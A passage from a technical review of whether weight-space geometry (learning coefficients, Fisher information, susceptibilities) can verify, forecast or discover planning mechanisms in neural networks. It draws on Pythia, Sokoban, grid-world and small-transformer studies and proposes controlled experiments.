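On natural text containing brackets, the correlation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. This test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. But deleting the stack directions there cut accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model evidently uses some of the same mechanism. Much weaker interventions gave similarly low correlations, so the size of the ablations doesn't explain the result either.

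The correlations also depend heavily on the choice of units. The main experiment scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When the researchers instead allowed every weight the same absolute range, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC doesn't depend on the units, but an estimate at a finite scale does. Anyone using geometry as confirmation should fix the units in advance, because it would be easy to pick the ones that give the best agreement.

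### A weight change is also an activation patch

A component affects the rest of the network only through its output. Suppose a researcher changes the component's weights, records its new outputs, restores the old weights and patches the recorded outputs into the original network. The network then makes exactly the same predictions as it did with the changed weights. Ji and colleagues proved this and checked it on sampled weight changes. The predictions matched perfectly for an MLP and to within about 0.00002 in log probability for an attention head, a difference they attribute to rounding.

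An LLC estimate for one component therefore averages the effects of many small activation patches. Wang and colleagues had already noted that one can regard the LLC as a kind of ablation. The two methods also overlap because zero-ablation is itself a weight change, which Ji and colleagues made by setting the component's output weights to zero.

This weakens the claim that geometry and intervention are independent. Both measure how strongly later layers respond to a component, so a component that later layers ignore will score zero on both. This overlap should produce some correlation by itself, and a correlation of 0.64 should be compared with that amount instead of with zero.

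Even so, the two methods can disagree. A single weight change has to produce the altered outputs on every input, and most patches copied from another input could not be produced that way. The methods also change a component's output in different directions and by different amounts. For example, setting all eight first-layer heads to zero lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 1.78 on artificial strings, but replacing their outputs with the average for each position (mean ablation) lowered it by only 0.14. The averages preserved most of the heads' contribution on these strings. Random weight changes would disturb that contribution too, so geometry and mean ablation could lead to quite different conclusions about the same heads.

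It seems fairest to treat weight geometry as a second set of interventions, chosen by a different rule, rather than as a second kind of evidence. The rule has some value because researchers don't have to choose a replacement for a component's output.

The identity also allows a sharper test. Ji and colleagues took the output changes that random weight changes had caused in one late head, kept only the part lying in three directions that encode the answer, and patched that part in. On artificial strings, it had 67% of the effect of the full change, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. The geometry was therefore consistent with the proposed mechanism on these strings, in a test that could easily have shown otherwise. On natural text, the same part had only 5% of the full effect.

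### Redundant heads mislead both methods

Ablation underrates a component if others can do the same job, and geometry based on small weight changes can underrate it too. Suppose two components have outputs *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and the network computes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The result stays 1 if only one output drops to zero, but falls to 0 if both do. As long as *b* is 1, the result doesn't depend on *a* at all, so neither ablation nor geometry detects *a*'s contribution, and the same is true of *b*. Only a test that changes both together can show that the network needs at least one of them.

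If the network adds the two outputs, geometry is misleading in the opposite way, making each component look essential on its own, as with the loss (*u* + *v*)².

Pythia's eight first-layer heads are an example of redundancy. At training step 32,000, the absolute effects of ablating them one at a time summed to 0.46, while ablating all eight together lowered the preference for the right bracket by 2.80. Over training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03).

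Measuring the group's geometry jointly doesn't solve the problem. At step 32,000, the joint LLC estimate was only 2% below the sum of the separate estimates. At the end of training, when the joint and separate ablation effects were much closer, it was 6% below. The gap between the LLC estimates didn't show when the heads were most redundant, probably because small weight changes never damage one head enough for compensation by the others to matter.

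Ji and colleagues had slightly more success with pairs of components. They measured how changing one component alters the network's response to the other, including effects that the Fisher information cannot capture. Across 43 pairs related to the circuit, this measure correlated with the extra effect of ablating both components, but the median correlations were only 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings. Comparable pairs outside the circuit had correlations of about 0.05.

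### Does the learning coefficient add anything to curvature?

These results don't necessarily show a need for singular learning theory. The LLC can register what curvature misses, but this hardly mattered in Pythia-1B. The LLC estimates at the final checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. At *s* = 10,000, the part of the estimate beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the total. The Fisher information is an old and widely used measure, and computing it doesn't require a sampler that is hard to run reliably.

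Wang and colleagues partly address this by comparing the LLC with the Hessian trace, a measure of the loss's total curvature, in their small model. The Hessian trace separated some types of head, but its curves were noisier than the LLC's, and one of the heads that continue repeated sequences looked much like the heads that memorise them. For the whole model, the Hessian trace also did not show a boundary between two stages of training that was visible in the LLC. On code, it was too noisy to interpret.

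Better curvature estimates might have removed much of this disadvantage, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their LLC sampler may also have moved the weights out of the region where curvature describes the loss. At their settings, if only the pull towards the trained weights limited movement, each weight would move by about 0.07, which may not be small for such a network.

Larger weight movements seem to capture something that local measures miss. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component, letting the weights move well outside the region that preserves predictions. Over training, these estimates followed how well a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46, and no local measure did. But the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates and the probe's performance may just share a slow trend.

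The sceptic is probably right about components of large language models at the scales measured so far. This weakens the case for the LLC more than the case for geometry, since curvature can also provide evidence against a proposed mechanism. A sensible test would compute the Fisher information first and use the LLC only where the loss is clearly not quadratic.

### A test on the Sokoban agent

No published study appears to have measured the LLC or the Fisher information of a Sokoban agent's kernels. Others could do so using the network and code that Taufeeque and colleagues released in 2024. Within a layer of that network, one channel influences another through four kernels of nine weights each, one kernel per gate. Researchers could compute the full Fisher information for these 36 weights, whereas a single head in Pythia-1B has about two million.

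Finding that the loss tightly constrains the plan extension kernels would not be enough to confirm the planning account. Erasing the path channels badly damages the agent, so the kernels that build their contents must matter, and the Pythia results suggest that important components generally have tighter geometry. Measuring on which levels the constraint tightens would be more informative. The planning account assigns each group of kernels a separate job, so the constraint on each group should depend on a different feature of the level.

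| Kernels | Levels where the loss should constrain them more | Comparison levels |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a path straight ahead | Long box routes | Short box routes |
| Turning a path | Routes with corners | Straight routes of the same length |
| Choosing between directions | Two routes of nearly equal strength | One open route |
| Reading out the next move | No large difference expected | Any of the above |

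Researchers could measure the constraint by recording the boards from ordinary games, changing a group of kernels slightly and computing the KL divergence from the agent's original move probabilities on the same boards. The boards should be recorded because one changed move would otherwise lead to a different game. Changing a kernel would amount to patching every square at every tick, a useful difference from the earlier interventions, most of which edited selected squares or whole channels.

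The controls are meant to avoid the problem found in Pythia. Each group needs comparison kernels from the same layer that connect channels outside the plan and have weights and inputs of similar size. Suppose the Fisher trace of the turning kernels rises from 3 on straight routes to 6 on routes with corners, while that of the comparison kernels rises from 2 to 4. Both have doubled because the levels with corners are harder, so the result doesn't support the planning account, which predicts a larger proportional increase for the turning kernels.

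Taufeeque and colleagues found between three and six channels for box pushes in each direction. Because one channel might compensate for changes to another, researchers would need to change kernels in groups. They would also need to repeat the measurement in a second set of units and use levels matched for the agent's confidence.

A further control would separate planning from local reactions by comparing pairs of levels that are identical around the agent and the nearest box, and differ only in an obstacle further along the route. The obstacle should affect how tightly the loss constrains the extension kernels during the first few moves if the agent is building a route past it, but not if the agent only reacts to nearby squares.

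The planning account would lose support if the turning kernels were no more sensitive to corners than the comparison kernels, or if every group tightened by the same proportion on every kind of difficult level. It would lose more support if the same result appeared in the four other networks where an automatic search found similar kernels. Researchers could define the groups and predictions using the first network, then test them on the other four.

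A failure to confirm the mechanism should count as evidence only after some checks. The measurement should at least show that the loss constrains the kernels that read out the next move, since both a planner and a reactive agent would need them. The boards should also include close decisions. Once one route has suppressed its rival, small changes to the kernels may not affect the move, so even a reliable planner's planning weights could seem unimportant.

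An existing result suggests that the constraint may be loose in one direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. If it still plays normally on small boards after this change, ordinary levels only weakly constrain the overall strength of these kernels. Under the planning account, curvature along this scaling direction should then be low on small boards and higher on long corridors, where a slightly weaker signal would fade before reaching the box.

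## Can weight geometry show planning forming earlier in training?

Weight geometry might help researchers detect planning early in training, even if it adds little to what interventions show about a finished network. In Sokoban, though, activations already reveal planning fairly early, so measuring the weights is only worthwhile if it provides information that activations don't.

### What probes show during training

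Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban agent every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes on 1,000 games played by that version of the agent and tested them on 500 more. They retrained the probes because the labels record where the agent and the boxes will go, which changes as the agent learns.

The probes' F1 scores at all three layers rose mostly near the start of training. After 50 million moves, they were still somewhat below the finished agent's scores, so the plans probably kept improving slightly.

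The researchers also repeated their five-step waiting experiment at each checkpoint and found that the agent's ability to improve its plan during the wait appeared early too. They then counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only if it waited. Across checkpoints, this number rose with both the probes' scores and the improvement during the wait, at every layer. Plans and the benefit from extra time therefore emerge at about the same point in training.

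The link between improving the plan and benefiting from the wait is the more telling result. Nearly everything about an agent improves during training, so two scores can rise together without being connected, but a plan that improves during a wait would explain why the wait helps. But all the checkpoints come from one training run. The steering experiments used the finished agent, so the curves don't show when the plan began to control the agent's moves.

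The probes may also have detected the plan later than it formed. Early in training, an agent makes many moves at random, so even a probe that decoded its plan perfectly would often fail to predict where it goes. If an agent follows its plan with probability 0.9 at each move, it has only a 35% chance of following a ten-move plan to the end. Low probe scores early in training could therefore result from random moves, a missing plan, or both.

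Suppose a probe can first read an agent's routes after 12 million moves, and waiting begins to help after 15 million. A change in the weight geometry at 15 million moves would only confirm what the agent's behaviour already shows. A change at 13 million would give some warning, but less than the probe does. Only a change before 12 million would give researchers information they could not have got from the activations. The evidence for these three possibilities varies widely.

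### A mouse on an open grid

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of agents that look for cheese. In place of the loss, they used the regret of the weights *w*,

G(*w*) = R_max − R(*w*),

where R(*w*) is the agent's expected return and R_max is the best achievable. The trade-off in the free energy formula then carries over, so the researchers predicted that training would move in jumps, with the regret falling and the LLC rising at each one.

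Extending the theory takes care because an agent generates its own data, which shifts as its policy changes. The proof requires that no episode can receive more reward than the best policy averages from the same start. This holds when each action always has the same effect and the network can represent an optimal policy. If the floor is icy and the agent sometimes slips, the best policy might average 0.8 while a lucky episode receives 1. That episode has a regret of −0.2, which violates the requirement. Elliott and colleagues relax the requirement slightly, but say that going further will take new techniques. Sokoban is a natural next case because it is deterministic.

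The theory also requires that the sampled regret not be too noisy. This condition holds automatically at optimal solutions but has to be checked at any others, including a mediocre policy that an agent has settled on partway through training. The theory is therefore least secure at the stage where an early warning would have to come from. A version of the formula that uses exact regret avoids this problem, and the LLC estimator targets that version.

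The mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid with no interior walls. In the main set of runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random in 60% of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, reduced by 2% for each extra step. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They chose these settings because two clear transitions appeared most often with them, and trained 25 networks this way. They then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase.

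| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The regret dropped at each transition while the LLC estimate rose, as predicted. These numbers describe the landscape at a fairly coarse scale. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret when the sampler disturbs the weights, so an estimate of 329 means the disturbed networks lost an average of about 0.33 in return, out of a maximum of 1. Elliott and colleagues warn that regret, unlike the usual loss, has an upper limit, so networks the sampler has pushed too far all have similarly high regret.

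The LLC estimate seems to measure something beyond regret. In the 23 runs with all three phases, the researchers ruled out a straight-line relationship between the two, though not a curved one. The last phase provides better evidence, because the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run although the policy hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to training reaching simpler weights for the same policy. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout, so it doesn't explain the fall.

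They also re-estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the top-left corner. The policies of the second and third phases both have zero regret on these levels, yet the LLC estimate often spiked or changed slope when the network moved between these phases. The estimates were noisy within and between runs. Still, the LLC changes may be the result most relevant to planning, because they suggest that geometry measured on easy levels can reveal a change that affects behaviour only on other levels. Researchers could try the same on Sokoban levels that a reactive agent solves as well as a planner does.

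None of this shows that the geometry changes before the behaviour does. The LLC estimate rises at each transition, not clearly before it. Elliott and colleagues did not measure a lead time, and six checkpoints per phase are probably too few to reveal a short one.

They did not test for planning either, and their task doesn't require it. On an open grid, moving towards the cheese is always optimal, so a compass like the one in the Manhattan taxi network would be enough for the third phase. The rise from 126 to 329 therefore shows how much more complex a network can become by learning to use a target.

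The timing of the transitions also turned out to be predictable without any measurement of the network. Let α be the share of levels with randomly placed cheese and γ the factor that discounts the reward at each step. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps before the network moves from the first phase to the second as

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

The formula was off by at most 9.1%. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 990 steps. Researchers can make this forecast before training starts, so a geometric warning would have to improve on it.

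### Stages in small transformers

The best case for an earlier signal comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights, and a smaller transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for what changed between boundaries. The language model's training had five stages.

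| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

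The LLC estimate fell from 6,500 to 8,500 steps, even though the model was building part of the mechanism for induction. In the cheese task, it rose with each new ability. A warning rule for planning therefore can't assume that the LLC will rise.

Some evidence of the induction mechanism appeared in the weights before the behaviour did. Between 900 and 6,500 steps, the heads that would later carry out induction began to read from and write to the same directions. Hoogland and colleagues say this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But they found it by comparing the weights of particular heads, not by measuring the LLC. They knew which heads to compare because they had seen which ones ended up doing induction, so someone watching the training live would have had no reason to pick them.

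Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, the regression model's performance on typical inputs kept improving while its LLC estimate fell markedly. Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Performance on typical inputs didn't reveal these changes, so Hoogland and colleagues' claim that the LLC can reveal developments "invisible in the loss" seems fair here. But the LLC did not necessarily reveal them first, because a simple test on large inputs showed the deterioration during the same stages.

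The method also finds its boundaries in hindsight, by smoothing the whole LLC curve and looking for places where its slope is close to zero. During training, nobody can tell a plateau from the end of all change until the curve moves again, so a live monitor would detect each boundary later than the training step reported for it.

The researchers found no change that matched the last of the five stages in either model. The two stage boundaries might mark real developments that other measurements missed, or they might be false alarms. The researchers saw similar stages when they retrained the models from different random starting points, but they do not claim that changes in geometry cause changes in behaviour.

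### Signals that come before the behaviour

Other measures of the loss landscape have changed well before networks generalised. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes 13 training runs on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions. The measure, the commutator defect, reflects how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In 11 of the runs, it spiked before the network learned to generalise. At the lowest learning rate, the spike came after only 2.6% of the training time the network needed to generalise.

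This is good evidence that the shape of the loss can change well before behaviour does. It is little help in judging how far to trust such a signal, because 12 of the 13 networks eventually generalised, and one failure is too few to estimate how often the commutator defect spikes when no new ability follows. The commutator defect is also a different measure from the LLC, and the task doesn't involve planning.

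It is harder for weight geometry to reveal planning before probes do than before the behaviour appears, because probes can also detect an ability early. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could extract the correct answer from a transformer's activations at checkpoints where the transformer could not yet do the task. The study also found that RankMe, an estimate of how many independent directions a set of activations uses, changed before the model learned each hard task, at every model size tested, but gave no early signal for easy tasks. RankMe doesn't require guessing the form of a plan, which removes part of the reason to prefer weight geometry.

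There is fair evidence that the LLC changes when behaviour changes. The evidence for a change before behaviour changes comes from other measures of the weights and concerns abilities other than planning. No published study appears to show any measure of weight geometry changing before a probe could read the relevant information.

### What a forecast has to get right

A warning's lead time means little without a count of false alarms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random starting points, and tried to predict when each would learn induction. The warning sign was a first-layer head beginning to attend to the previous token. It appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and the networks learned induction in almost exactly the order in which they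 showed the sign (rank correlation 0.977).

A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps. Correlation alone therefore can't show whether a signal predicts an event or detects it soon after it starts. The correlations between plans and the benefit from waiting have the same limitation.

Howe also trained control networks that could not learn induction, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The 30 other networks all learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so only the controls could reveal a false alarm. A rule that raised the alarm at step 5,000 in every run would have given at least 650 steps of warning for each of those 30, and usually more than the real alarm did, but it would also have gone off in every control.

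The real alarm did not go off in those controls. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed these false alarms. The LLC could be much more prone to false alarms, since almost any new skill might change it.

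In separate grokking experiments, Howe tried a measure that, like the LLC, needed no labels. It seemed to predict generalisation 34,200 steps in advance, but it failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than approaching generalisation.

### A test on Sokoban checkpoints

Researchers could apply the same standard to planning, but they would have to train a new set of agents and save checkpoints during training, because the 50 checkpoints from a single Sokoban agent can't provide a false-alarm rate. A reasonable set would be 40 ordinary agents and 80 controls that don't need to plan. If each run stopped after 50 million moves, all 120 would use about as much compute as 24 full runs.

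A checkpoint every million moves is too coarse to measure a short lead, so they might save one every 250,000. Before training the agents, they would fix five things:

1. **When planning appears in behaviour.** This could be the first of two consecutive checkpoints at which five steps of waiting let the agent solve at least 30 more of 1,000 fixed levels.
2. **When a probe can read the plan.** The probe's score should exceed that of a probe trained on the raw picture by a set margin. To reduce the noise in the labels, the agent should always take its most likely move while the researchers collect them.
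3. **What counts as a geometric alarm.** This should be a change, in either direction, in how tightly the agent's predictions constrain its recurrent weights, compared with other weights in the same network.
4. **The false-alarm rate.** The geometric alarm and the probe should each go off in at most 5% of controls.
5. **The final set of runs.** Researchers would choose the thresholds on 20 ordinary agents and 20 controls, then apply them once to the rest.

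Waiting might also help a reactive agent, so the behavioural criterion needs a second check. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs later. To solve at least half of these levels, the finished agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 4, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A network that extends its plan along the corridor should show this pattern. A checkpoint could count as planning only if it needs longer waits for longer corridors.

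The geometric alarm has to treat all the recurrent weights alike. Researchers know which kernels extend the plan in the finished networks, but using that knowledge at an early checkpoint would be hindsight, as it was for the induction heads. They could later trace those kernels back through training to explain an alarm, but not to score it.

Compute limits the choice of measure. For each LLC estimate on the cheese task, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels in all. Bush and colleagues trained their entire agent on 250 million individual moves. At each checkpoint, researchers could instead repeat the measurement on recorded boards proposed for the finished agent, which would take far less compute. They could save the regret-based LLC for a few checkpoints around each alarm. They wouldn't need to know the best solution to every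 level, because R_max cancels when they subtract one regret from another.

The controls are the hardest part to design. Removing the extra ticks isn't enough, because Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in an agent without them. Half the controls could train on levels where every box has a clear, straight push to its nearest target. They would still have to learn to walk, push and finish a level, so their geometry should change considerably. The other half could play the same easy levels but see the board only before their first move. They would have to use their recurrent weights to remember the positions of boxes and walls, but wouldn't have to build difficult routes. Researchers should check all the controls for planning with the probe and the waiting test, and decide beforehand what to do with any that pass.

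Eighty controls are warranted because a small number cannot show that false alarms are rare. If 10 controls produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 controls with no false alarms, so the final test should include 60.

Holding both alarms to the same false-alarm rate also prevents researchers from creating a lead by accident. Suppose the geometric measure and the probe's score both rise steadily between 5 million and 25 million moves. An alarm set at a tenth of the geometric rise would go off at 7 million moves, and one set at half of the probe's rise would go off at 15 million. The geometry would seem to lead by 8 million moves even though the two curves have the same shape. This is a real risk with planning, which may well develop gradually rather than abruptly.

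The alarm's lead over planning should be reported both in moves and as a share of the time before planning appears. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between the alarm and induction more than doubled, but the alarm still came about 84% of the way to induction.

If geometry's alarm came before the probe's in at least 15 of the 20 final runs, that would be good evidence that geometry shows planning earlier, because it would happen only about 2% of the time if geometry had no real lead. This result seems unlikely, both because researchers already know exactly what to label in Sokoban and because the geometry of a typical component in Pythia-1B mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model. A geometric alarm that came after the probe's but before the benefit from waiting would add little in Sokoban, but it could still be useful in a network whose plans nobody knows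 how to label.

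## Can weight geometry find planning that activation methods miss?

Researchers had a good idea of what a plan in Sokoban would look like before they found one, but another network might plan in a way that the usual tests on activations miss.

A probe may use the wrong labels, as when Bush and colleagues labelled the Sokoban agent's future actions by time step instead of by square.

The test inputs may also never require planning. If Hanna and Ameisen had used only professions that take "a", such as "lawyer" and "doctor", removing the planned noun would have shown almost nothing.

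Patching one component at a time may miss planning that is spread across several components. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break, so patching one might not change the rhyme. Ji and colleagues also mention backup heads, which can take over when researchers remove the head that normally does the job.

Finally, a network may compute a plan and then not follow it, as when Leela finds a sacrifice in its middle layers but plays a safer move.

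Weight geometry helps most with the first problem, because it needs no labels for the plan. It handles shared work no better than single ablations do, as the redundant heads in Pythia-1B showed. It may do worse with discarded plans. If later layers ignore a plan completely, changing the weights that produced it cannot change the loss, whereas a probe could still read the plan. Weight geometry is therefore most likely to help find plans that affect the output but have an unfamiliar form. To find them, it would have to distinguish networks that behave alike but work differently.

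### Two rules for checking brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied transformers that judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, as "(()())" is and "))((" is not. A model could check the nesting, or it could only check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training data left out every string on which these two rules disagree, so a model can get a perfect score with either. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because a nesting model rejects them and a counting model accepts them.

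The researchers took 30 two- and three-layer models that Li and colleagues had trained. They measured susceptibilities for the whole network on 1,024 training strings, to estimate how counting each string slightly more would affect the loss around the trained weights. They then compared the three models that were most accurate on the excluded strings (about 91%) with the three that were least accurate (0% to 11%).

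Many of the strings with the largest differences were easy to describe. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and the running count of closing parentheses is higher than that of opening ones for most of the string. Both rules reject all these strings, so a model's answers to them don't show which rule it uses.

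Wang and Murfet wanted to use such strings to control which rule new models would learn. Let χ be a table of susceptibilities with one row per rule and one column per training string. A small change *h* in the weights given to the strings should change the two rules' measures by χ*h*. For a desired change *d*, the smallest suitable reweighting is

*h* = χ⁺*d*,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the reweighting that favours nesting is proportional to the counting row minus the nesting row. The researchers used this simple difference to choose strings.

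They made two new training sets. One replaced just over a third of the incorrect strings with almost nested ones, and the other replaced about two thirds with almost equal ones. They then trained 100 new models on each of them and 100 on the original set.

| Training set | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

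All 100 models trained on the set with more almost nested strings learned to count, which was predictable from the geometry. The researchers measured the LLCs of 15 existing models on this set. The nesting models had substantially higher LLCs than on the original data, while the counting models' LLCs had hardly changed. This shift should favour counting.

The other set was meant to raise the LLCs of the counting models. It worked instead because LLCs fell in all the models, and fell most in the nesting ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. Another possible reason is that their susceptibilities track the average of the original loss, whereas an LLC on new data uses the new loss. Data that only makes the loss steeper can give a negative susceptibility without changing the LLC, so susceptibilities are imperfect predictors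 of LLCs.

This is still the best evidence from trained networks that geometry can reflect a difference that is not visible in behaviour. The researchers changed which rule the models learned by changing only the mix of strings that both rules classify identically. But they first sorted the models by their accuracy on the excluded strings, rather than discovering the two rules from geometry. Someone looking for an unknown form of planning could not sort models this way. The researchers also report no comparison with strings chosen by a simpler method, such as curvature.

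The LLC probably influences which rule a model learns without fully determining it. Under the theory, the simpler of two solutions with equal loss is more probable by a factor of about *n*^δλ, where *n* is the number of training strings and δλ is the difference between the solutions' LLCs. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 1 would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1. But the original data produced models of both kinds, so either the two LLCs are very close or ordinary training differs considerably from Bayesian inference.

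### Speeding up and blocking an induction circuit

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet controlled how strongly a known mechanism developed. They used a language model with three million weights and 16 attention heads, and computed a susceptibility for every head on every token. The second-largest direction of variation in the susceptibilities separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence, which induction heads predict, from other tokens.

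The researchers then trained new models with the loss on tokens at that end of the scale multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models for each setting. Almost no induction heads formed at 0, while at 2 and 4 they formed earlier than normal. The models with normal weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, but those at 4 often had three.

Someone could probably get a similar result by using a simple program to find repeated text and then changing that text's weight. The geometric method found these tokens without labels, which could be useful for a mechanism that nobody knows how to describe. However, the researchers recognised the direction as induction only because earlier work had already explained the circuit. Calculating the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

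A stronger mechanism did not reliably come with a larger signal. In the first model trained at each setting, the induction direction accounted for 1.0% of the variation at a weighting of 0, 3.0% at the normal weighting and 2.2% at a weighting of 4, even though the models at 4 tended to have more induction heads.

### Would a planner have a higher or lower coefficient?

Suppose two Sokoban agents have equal regret on the same levels, but one plans and the other relies on stored reactions. No published study appears to have compared the LLCs of two such agents, and there are reasonable arguments for either agent having the higher LLC.

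A planner can reuse its rules, as the Sokoban agent does when it extends a path with the same few kernels wherever the box is. A network that stores reactions needs more weights for each new kind of situation. If each reaction added 2 to the LLC and the planning machinery added 300 in total, the planner would be simpler once there were more than 150 kinds of situation. In the small language model, memorising heads had higher LLCs than rule-following ones, which fits this argument. But with fewer kinds of situation the reactions would be simpler, so the answer depends partly on how varied the training levels are.

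On the other hand, a planner needs many parts that work together, such as the Sokoban agent's separate groups of kernels. A reactive agent doesn't need these parts, and its reactions may overlap enough that errors in one hardly matter. In the cheese task, the LLC rose each time the mouse learned a more capable policy. Wang and Murfet similarly suggest that training might favour a simple policy such as "go to the corner" over "go to the cheese", even if the simple policy has higher regret. Neither example settles the question here, because the policies in each example differ in regret.

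The precision a planner needs does not necessarily give it a high LLC. Suppose a rule has a small error *u* and the agent applies it ten times along a route. The errors add up to 10*u*, so the loss is 100*u*² instead of *u*². That constrains the weight more tightly, but the LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

In practice, though, the sampler's pull makes the estimate depend on how steeply the loss rises. With the settings that Wang and Murfet used for the bracket models (*n*β = 100 and γ = 500), a weight with loss *ku*² contributes 100*k* / (200*k* + 500) to the estimate. The table compares a planner with ten such rules to a store of 1,000 reactions, each needed on one level in a thousand. Each rule or reaction is assumed to depend on a separate weight.

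| Agent | Weights | *k* for each weight | True LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 | 100 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Stored reactions | 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.2 |

The true LLC of the reactive agent is 100 times that of the planner, but its estimated LLC is about 1/24 of the planner's. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that the estimate can reverse the true order, because weights that rarely matter barely affect it.

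Even accurate LLCs would not be enough to show which of two agents plans, or whether either does. If one agent had an LLC of 200 and the other 300, and the gap were larger than the usual variation between training runs, we could conclude only that their loss landscapes probably differ. In the cheese task, the LLC estimate varied between runs, and over time within each run, even when the policy stayed much the same.

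No value of the LLC is a signature of planning. A single LLC is better suited to rejecting specific claims, such as the claim that two networks are the same except for the order of their units. If that were true, they should have the same LLC.

### Planning that happens only rarely

Planning would also have little effect on the estimate if the network rarely needed it. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) prove a related result for language models.

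They treat the probabilities of each continuation after each context as a large table, and use singular value decomposition to break the table into patterns ordered by strength. In ordinary text, the strong patterns include "to" after "in order" and a closing bracket after "(ii". In the simplest case, a context always leads to one continuation that never follows anything else, and the pattern's strength is the square root of its probability. A pattern that occurs once in a million cases therefore has a strength of 0.001.

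Deleting the weak patterns leaves a simplified version of the data. Suppose that, near the trained weights, switching to this version changes the gradient by less than A and the loss by less than B. Chen and Murfet show that, given enough data and a sampler with a constant step size, the two LLC estimates will very probably differ by less than roughly

*n*βQA / (γ/(*n*β) − M) + 2*n*βB.

Here Q and M limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move. Researchers used *n*β = 10 and γ = 300 for a model with 6.9 billion weights. If Q is 10, M is 20, and A and B are both 0.001, the estimates differ by less than 0.03, which is too small to notice in practice.

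However, the theorem may not apply to real models. With these settings it requires M to be below 30, and Chen and Murfet cite a small image network whose largest curvature was about 150. They found no figures for large transformers. The proof also requires large batches of data, while researchers normally use small ones. The paper includes no LLC measurements. It shows that estimates can miss weak patterns under certain conditions, but not which patterns they miss in any particular network.

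A rough calculation shows why rare planning would be hard to detect. Suppose a language model needs a plan for one token in 10,000, and losing the plan raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.0002. With *n*β = 10, planning would add at most 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 to the LLC estimate, which would be too small to distinguish from noise if the total were in the hundreds.

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature β as a kind of resolution dial. Raising *n*β to 10,000 would let the same plan add as much as 2 to the estimate, but the sampler would need much smaller steps. Researchers could also choose inputs on which the model needs to plan more often. If one token in ten needed a plan, the plan could add that much even with *n*β = 10.

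What the LLC measures depends on the choice of inputs, as it did for the bracket models. If no level in the dataset has a dead end, weights that only detect dead ends can change without affecting the loss, so they add nothing to the LLC. Weight geometry can therefore also miss planning when the test set doesn't require it.

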